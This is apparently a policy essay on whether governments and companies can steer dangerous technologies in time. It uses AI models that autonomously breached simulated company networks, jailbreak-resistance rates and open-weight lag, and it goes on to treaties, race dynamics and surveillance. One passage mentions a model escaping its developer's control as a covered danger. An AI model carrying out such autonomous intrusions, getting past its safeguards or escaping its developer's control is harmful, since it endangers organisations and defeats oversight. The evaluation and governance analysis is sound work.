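AI's hacking ability has been growing much faster than that. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 80 per cent time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two leading models beat even that trend. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows fivefold in the time it took to produce a Covid-19 vaccine and about 16-fold in the time California took to get its law.

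These durations partly reflect how urgent people thought the matter was. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support a bipartisan AI bill, according to the legal think tank LawAI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft appeared on 4 June 2026. That was only two months after Anthropic announced the model, which is very fast for Congress, but by early December Congress still had not passed any of the major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI.

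One of those proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet*. At AISI's February rate, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow 14-fold in that time.

### The test of 2026

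AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its designers built in a route for the attacker and provided no active defenders. No publicly released model had completed it before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's other range.

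AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two had succeeded. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

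Progress was even faster than the eight months from April to December suggest. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes that GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after the first model completed the easier range. AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year, but they were still too cautious.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons why the result doesn't prove that AI can break into any well-protected company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. These caveats matter much more for judging the danger than for judging the pace of progress, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

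The events of 2026 fit the pacing problem better than the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers had warned for years that AI might automate hacking, and AISI had been measuring its ability to do so since 2023. Governments knew what was coming and roughly how to defend against it, but had less time than they expected.

### How long a lead lasts

Limits on the leading AI models can keep a capability scarce only until someone releases an equally capable model whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

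The AI engineer Sebastian Raschka estimates this interval by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as each open one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises his finding that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights were released. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had released a better open model. The lag grows by a day each day and drops suddenly at the next strong open release, so any single figure depends on the date of measurement.

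Open models are further behind on hacking. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. In July, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's gap was larger for complete attacks on a simulated network than for short, separate tasks. If AISI's July range still holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability between about January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says this will probably happen during 2027.

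Many attackers will have to wait longer, because the best open models are too large for ordinary computers. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on a general index of ability. A government or a rich criminal group could rent the hardware, so the extra delay mainly affects less capable attackers.

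If Congress had passed the SAFE AI Act in early December 2026, most of its measures would start in June 2028. If open models trail closed ones by three to seven months, they would have caught up with the closed models of December 2026 some 11 to 15 months before the measures started. The act could still restrain abilities that were new in 2028, but it would come too late to keep the abilities of December 2026 models scarce.

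A pause by the leading companies could gain somewhat more time than the lag suggests. Developers of open models learn from the leaders' research and sometimes train on answers from the leaders' models, so a pause would probably slow them too, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Promises made in advance

A conditional commitment saves time because a company or government decides what to do before the danger appears. OpenAI's commitment on hacking had its first serious test in August 2026. The company rates a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused some training.

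OpenAI acted on the possibility that a model had passed the Critical threshold, more than three months before AISI published results that support that rating. This is good evidence that a commitment can work faster than a law. It also shows that a threshold can be useful before anyone is sure a model has passed it.

But OpenAI had prepared the trigger better than the response. The April 2025 version of its safety framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which left part of the response to be worked out later. The company then improved its safeguards. OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden hacking, and found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would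 have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. OpenAI also monitors accounts, which should catch some people who keep trying.

Companies have also rewritten their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities its framework tracks. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that no longer committed it to pause on its own, since less careful developers might carry on.

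Some revision is healthy, because the people who set thresholds in 2023 were guessing about models that did not exist yet. But a promise gives outsiders little assurance if a company can weaken it just before it would constrain the company. A revision made long before any model nears the threshold deserves more trust than one made just before a release.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is two years of progress in one year, whether observed or only expected. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Acting on expectation is the right way to escape the Collingridge dilemma, because a company that waits for clear proof has no time left to prepare.

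It is less clear that Anthropic was early. Five days before its statement, METR had published an estimate that the pace had roughly doubled, which is close to the threshold itself. Anthropic may therefore have been late to recognize a change already under way, although METR's estimate covered only some kinds of work. Because the threshold depends on expectations, the company also has a lot of discretion over when to declare that it has been passed.

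Companies can act fastest when they need nobody else's agreement, as OpenAI did when it paused training in September after a single incident. But a decision made alone does not stop the developers who are a few months behind.

### Powers that governments already have

Governments can sometimes act almost as quickly under existing law. In June 2026, Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two models stopped on 12 June because of export controls. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and users had the models back the next day.

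This is a strong reply to the pacing problem, at least for a government with authority over the developer. But officials were using export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and contain no standard for what a developer must show before a suspended model can safely return.

A new law could create a more suitable power before it is needed. Under a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, independent evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department could ask a federal judge to halt the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

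Once in force, this procedure might take only days, so it would largely solve the pacing problem for the dangers it covers. It would help less with the Collingridge dilemma, because evaluators would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and close, which tends to become clear only late. A law meant to gain lead time would also need to let officials require less burdensome precautions on weaker evidence, and reserve the court-ordered halt for emergencies.

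### Defences that need no forecast

Another way to avoid the dilemma is to build defences that work whatever the attack is. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install security fixes within hours, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. It also advised them to replace internet-facing systems that nobody can monitor or repair. This was already standard advice for defending against human hackers, so an organisation that followed it years ago did not need to predict anything about AI.

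Biology offers similar opportunities. Sandberg, for example, recommends vaccines that protect against whole classes of pathogens. The United States already stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although the last natural case of the disease was in 1977.

General defences can still arrive late if organisations are slow to adopt them. An organisation that began preparing when Mythos Preview appeared in April had about five months before GPT-6 Astra came out. It will have had 9 to 12 months by the time open models catch up with Astra, if the lag AISI measured still holds. That is enough time to change how staff log in and to test backups, but often too little to replace an old computer system the whole organisation depends on. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British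 companies' networks on their own.

Some dangers have no adequate general defence, so prevention has to work in time. Adamala and colleagues do not expect protections against mirror bacteria to be sufficient, and good backups would not help much against an AI system far more capable than the people trying to control it.

### Keeping choices reversible

Collingridge thought control was possible despite his dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that he criticised the dilemma himself and proposed ways to keep technologies controllable. His main advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure because they are expensive to reverse. Large AI data centres have most of these features.

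How a developer releases a model matters for the same reason. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can do either once the company publishes the weights. A developer could offer a model through its own service for several months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. Users would go without some benefits during the wait, such as keeping their data private and adapting the model to their own work.

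Laws can be reversible too. The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) that if officials must regulate a technology before they understand it well, they should be able to tighten or loosen the rules as they learn. The discussion draft that Trahan released with Representative Jay Obernolte in June would require audits of the largest AI developers every six months. Its main requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Expiry makes a mistaken rule easier to remove, but it also gives opponents of a good rule another chance to end it.

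Competition makes technological choices harder to reverse. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge thought that rivals tend to race along one path and stop exploring others. His method also depends on learning from mistakes, which is impossible if a mistake kills everyone. The method can still help people choose smaller steps, so that most mistakes are survivable.

### Where the objection succeeds

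Parson compared the dilemma with several decades of experience and found it often less severe than Collingridge feared. Governments have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as engines that emit known pollutants. They have also done well with nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in several layers of protection because they cannot foresee every failure. Parson tentatively adds dangerous scientific research to these successes, since funders can pause it and the researchers tend to know one another, but concedes that humanity may just have been lucky.

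Governments have struggled more when nobody knew how a technology caused harm, as with the chemicals that destroyed ozone, or when the harm depended on how millions of people chose to use a product. They have also struggled with loosely defined fields such as AI and synthetic biology. Many of the successes came after the damage had begun. Regulators cut car pollution after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, and that delay was tolerable only because the damage was gradual and partly reversible.

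The objection is therefore weak for mirror bacteria. The danger is specific, few laboratories could work towards creating them, and experts expect that to be at least a decade away. Researchers apparently stopped trying within months of the warning, while governments were still considering what to do. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed how quantum computers could break common encryption. That warning has left enough time to develop new ciphers, but the old ones may still be replaced too late to protect secrets that have to last for decades.

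Steering advanced AI is too slow if work on a law or treaty starts only after tests reveal a particular capability. In 2026 the next major capability arrived in five months, faster than any response in the table. Slowness is a much weaker objection when powers and safeguards are ready beforehand, as long as only a few companies have the dangerous model.

The objection that steering is too slow is almost completely right once a dangerous capability is cheap and widely available. Parson's example is gene-editing kits that hobbyists could buy for about $200. He thought society could either intervene earlier, during research and innovation, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine". Published model weights present a similar choice. The decision has to come before release, when people know least about what users will do with the model, so Collingridge's dilemma remains as hard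 in this case as he described it.

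## Who would steer, and what harm could steering do?

If many developers can each publish a dangerous model, the least cautious one decides for everyone whether such a model is released. Steering therefore depends on people making some decisions together. But a body strong enough to enforce joint decisions could also misuse its power, and some critics fear this misuse more than the technologies the body would control.

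### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful project becomes more likely to go ahead as more actors are able to start it alone, even if they all mean well. If each of 10 actors independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one proceeds. With 50 actors, the chance is 92 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, treat each actor's estimate of a project's value as the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50 per cent, and if each can act alone, one is enough for the project to go ahead.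 If the four instead averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would go ahead only about 2 per cent of the time.

In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting so few to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and landowners who had decided against importing rabbits could not protect themselves from his mistake.

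The same arithmetic makes protective projects more likely to be funded. If each of ten funders has only a 30 per cent chance of recognising a good one, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it. Sandberg concludes that a variety of funders is valuable in itself. But projects that only look protective are also more likely to find a funder. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies.

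The curse works in reverse for agreements, because any party whose consent is needed can block them. If 20 governments must all ratify a good treaty and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance of failure is 64 per cent. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, adopted in 1996, is still not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it haven't. Some of these holdouts are pursuing their own interests rather than misjudging everyone's, but they still block the treaty.

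Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the curse. These people can share their evidence before deciding, or require more of it. In one version of the model, each of four actors should proceed only if their own estimate of the action's value is at least 1, rather than just above zero. They can also let somebody else decide. The working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss. Bostrom and colleagues prefer deferring to existing laws and customs, and mention a group of scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could help make biological weapons.

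*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as the 2016 paper concedes, history doesn't clearly support conformity. Many reformers and scientists did good by ignoring what most of their contemporaries thought. This is a strong objection to conformity as a general habit, but a much weaker one for the rare decisions that nobody can reverse, such as releasing an organism or publishing a model's weights.

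### Why rivals rush

In a race, each side also wants to win. Suppose two developers are competing to build a very powerful AI. A careful launch carries a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone, and a hasty one 20 per cent. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and if both take the same approach, each has an even chance of being first. Each developer scores a safe win as 100 and catastrophe as 0. The table gives a developer's expected score when it values a rival's safe win at 20 and at 80.

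| Situation | Rival's victory worth 20 | Rival's victory worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 57 | 85.5 |
| It rushes, the rival is careful | 80 | 80 |
| Both rush | 48 | 72 |
| It is careful, the rival rushes | 16 | 64 |

In the first column, each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush, accept four times the risk and end up worse off than if both had been careful. In the second column, a developer does better by being careful if its rival is careful, and by rushing if its rival rushes.

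Supporters of cooperation reply, correctly, that rivals share an interest in survival. The table already includes this interest, since extinction scores zero for everyone. It prevents the race only if losing is tolerable (in this example, worth more than about 68) and each side can check that the other is being careful. An agreement can help with both by promising the loser a share of the benefits and allowing inspections.

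The Cold War offers some support for this. Both superpowers feared nuclear war, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Sandberg notes that the treaty against chemical weapons has a fairly effective enforcement body. Even so, some states have used chemical weapons since that treaty took effect.

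### What governments had agreed by late 2026

Governments made few promises about AI in November 2026, though they discussed it a great deal. The journalist Catherine Thorbecke reported that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

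On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reports that the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

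The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four parts: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards first.

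G20 declarations are political promises that aren't legally binding, so even a successful summit would leave enforcement to each country. The rules that legally bind AI companies are regional or domestic, such as the EU's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI.

Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the summit, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times). If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold between his announcement and the summit. The institute also told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Even if governments promised to inspect such systems, inspectors could not yet certify them as safe.

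American support is uncertain too. In a September post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (quoted in Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). His remarks after Shenzhen were more favourable. Many of the leading developers are American, so any agreement without the United States would leave them out.

### Surveillance and world government

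In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would protect civilisation if a future invention let almost anyone destroy a city with common materials. If one person in a million would do it, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom concludes that general protection against such inventions would require surveillance good enough to catch nearly everyone who tried. Protection against states that gain from using a destructive technology would require global governance strong enough to restrain them.

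As an example of such surveillance, he describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would examine the recordings, and officers would check anything suspicious. He calculates that, at about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom says the danger is a reason in favour of these powers, and that the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not say whether the powers would be desirable overall, and warns that they could protect despots from rebellion or let one bad ideology take over the whole world. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials. But he argues that a surveillance system might have to exist before the invention does, because there may be no time to build one afterwards, and many readers have taken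 this as a recommendation.

Maxwell Tabarrok replies in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that such a state would probably increase existential risk. It would have to crush dissent to keep its power, and it would have reasons to prevent any progress that might create rivals. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. It also might not use its power to reduce risk. Almost every country, for example, subsidises its farmers because a small and well-organised group benefits, although economists have long considered this wasteful. Tabarrok thinks cheap vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered pandemic without such a state.

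Commenters on the essay answered that Tabarrok had overstated what Bostrom recommends, and that if vaccines were enough, the pathogen would not be the kind of invention Bostrom had in mind. They also objected to Tabarrok's claim that discovering a danger and its antidote together would keep people safe. An attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replied that he meant antidotes powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger. That makes his claim true by definition but leaves open whether such an antidote exists, and nobody has found one for mirror bacteria.

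Tabarrok would rather leave decisions about technology to individuals, since other people's different choices limit the damage from any one mistake. This works for most inventions but not for irreversible ones, where the unilateralist's curse applies and other people's caution can't undo a release. He is more persuasive when he warns about the state, because a worldwide government would have no outside rival to correct it, so its mistakes could be just as hard to reverse.

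Another criticism, from the essay *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, is that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If the share were one in a billion rather than one in a million, there would be about eight such people instead of 8,000, and ordinary policing might be enough to stop them. Nobody knows the true share, and it could be different for a weapon that destroys a city than for one that kills everybody, including the attacker.

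Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's solution but asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He sees plenty of room for improvement because most existing systems have little outside oversight and seldom divide the work among bodies with different motives. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. These ideas are promising, but nobody has shown that such safeguards would survive a government determined to remove them.

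### Who decides which risks are worth taking?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the research field as well as governments. They say its dominant approach assumes technological determinism, the belief that technologies arrive more or less regardless of what people decide. Researchers who believe this give little thought to stopping dangerous work and instead recommend changing the order of inventions. Cremer and Kemp ask why speeding up some technologies and slowing others worldwide should be easier than banning the dangerous ones.

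They argue that restraint is possible, citing the 1970s treaty against military weather modification, which governments agreed after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The treaty appears to have curtailed further research. Sandberg, discussing the same treaty, points out that the technology was limited and unreliable, and that useful military weather control still doesn't exist, so governments were giving up very little.

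The question of who would steer has a good answer when the aim is to advance a technology such as a vaccine, because that needs only one willing funder. Delaying selected technologies worldwide, like banning them, needs almost every government, and it also takes finer judgement about which to delay and for how long. Supporters who dismiss bans as unrealistic should therefore be just as doubtful about worldwide delays.

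Cremer and Kemp also object that a small and unrepresentative group is making judgements for everyone. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of the money. The field's values are unusual too. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would be a catastrophe. Someone who would be content with that future has much less reason to accept dangerous research for its benefits.

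This criticism matters most for the choice between steering technology and stopping it. It matters less for protection against pandemics or nuclear war, which people with very different values want to prevent. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction is bad.

Cremer and Kemp call the harm that a remedy might do "response risk". The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led it to give the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. Governments that were already struggling may have used more powers, so the study is weak evidence that the powers caused deaths. But the examples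 show that a frightened public will accept measures that are hard to withdraw later.

### Incumbents and lost benefits

Established companies can use safety rules against competitors. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, and Sandberg attributes this largely to lobbying by the dairy industry, since such bans protected it from a cheaper product. He also mentions attempts in the US Congress, supported by the music and film industries, to outlaw the phonograph and the video recorder.

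AI companies could benefit in the same way. An audit that costs $10 million a year would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, but could ruin a start-up. Whether a rule favours the leading companies depends partly on its form. A licence that every developer must obtain tends to protect them, while a limit on the most capable models restrains them first. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as long as they can't build the dangerous models.

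A rule can be justified even if a company that supports it would profit from it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, backed international limits on them, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. The limits were still justified, and the evidence for them had come from independent scientists. Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI, however, comes from companies that would profit or lose from the rules.

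Delay can also deprive people of benefits. In 2000, scientists announced golden rice, engineered to help prevent vitamin A deficiency, which can cause blindness and death among poor children. The Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, in 2021, but a court revoked the approval in 2024. Regulation and opposition caused only part of the delay, because the first version contained too little of the nutrient and breeding the trait into local varieties took years. But those who might have benefited, mostly poor children, had little influence over how cautious regulators were.

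Restrictions can even shift a technology towards its worst uses. Tabarrok's example is enriching uranium with lasers, which could make both nuclear power and nuclear weapons cheaper. Electricity companies would obey a ban on the method, but North Korea probably would not.

### Which forms of steering are dangerous?

Some of these objections are weak against a donor who pays for germ-killing lamps. They get stronger the more power a measure requires over people who disagree with it.

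| Measure | Who has to agree | Power over others | Most serious objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding vaccines or air cleaning | One funder | Very little | The funder may misjudge what is protective |
| A company pausing its own work | One company | Very little | Rivals carry on |
| Conditions on public research money | One government | Over those who take the money | Private work escapes |
| Licences for AI developers | One legislature | Over an industry | Incumbents may shape the rules |
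| A worldwide ban with inspections | Nearly every government | Over everyone who could do the work | One refusal can spoil it, and inspectors may abuse their power |

Even funding can do some harm. Nielsen is uneasy about solving the problems of technology with more technology, because doing so transfers power to the people who build it. Rich donors can also draw researchers towards the dangers that the donors worry about most. But other donors can fund other work, and nobody has to take part.

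The last row covers very different degrees of intrusion. Enforcing a ban on training the most advanced AI would, for now, mean inspecting large data centres and tracking chips that only a few companies can make, without watching people at home. Enforcing a ban on a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen would require home surveillance. Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance therefore applies only to dangers that anyone could create at home.

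That difference may not last. As training methods improve, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller facilities to enforce the same limit. People who fear a surveillance state therefore also have a reason to support early protective work. If defences are ready before the capability becomes cheap, governments will have less reason to monitor everyone who might obtain it.

### Making steering accountable

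Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider and approve policies against catastrophic risks. Governments have tried such assemblies on other subjects, with mixed results. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and about two thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, 150 citizens chosen by lot made 149 proposals on climate change in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but his government rejected or weakened many of them.

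The French assembly took about nine months, which is too long for deciding what to do about a newly dangerous AI model. An assembly could more usefully settle rules in advance, such as what evidence a government needs before it suspends a model. The assembly might well be more cautious than experts would be. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge complaints that the public is already too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A national assembly also can't represent people in other countries, who would share the risk.

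Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a power. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then repeatedly renewed them. Each deadline gave opponents a chance to change the law, but it took an illegal leak to bring about a major change. Congress ended the mass collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, almost 14 years after the act passed and two years after Edward Snowden disclosed the program. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in 2020.

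Independent review can supply the missing evidence more safely than a leak. In 2014 a US oversight board with access to classified material found no case in which the phone-records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year. But reviewers are independent only as long as the government they criticise can't easily dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving too few for it to function fully.

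They also need money, access and the freedom to publish what they find. At Anthropic, METR had access but was only partly free to publish. Governments have their own evaluators, with very unequal resources. The American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. On that budget, it would struggle to check the claims of companies that spend billions on a single generation of models.
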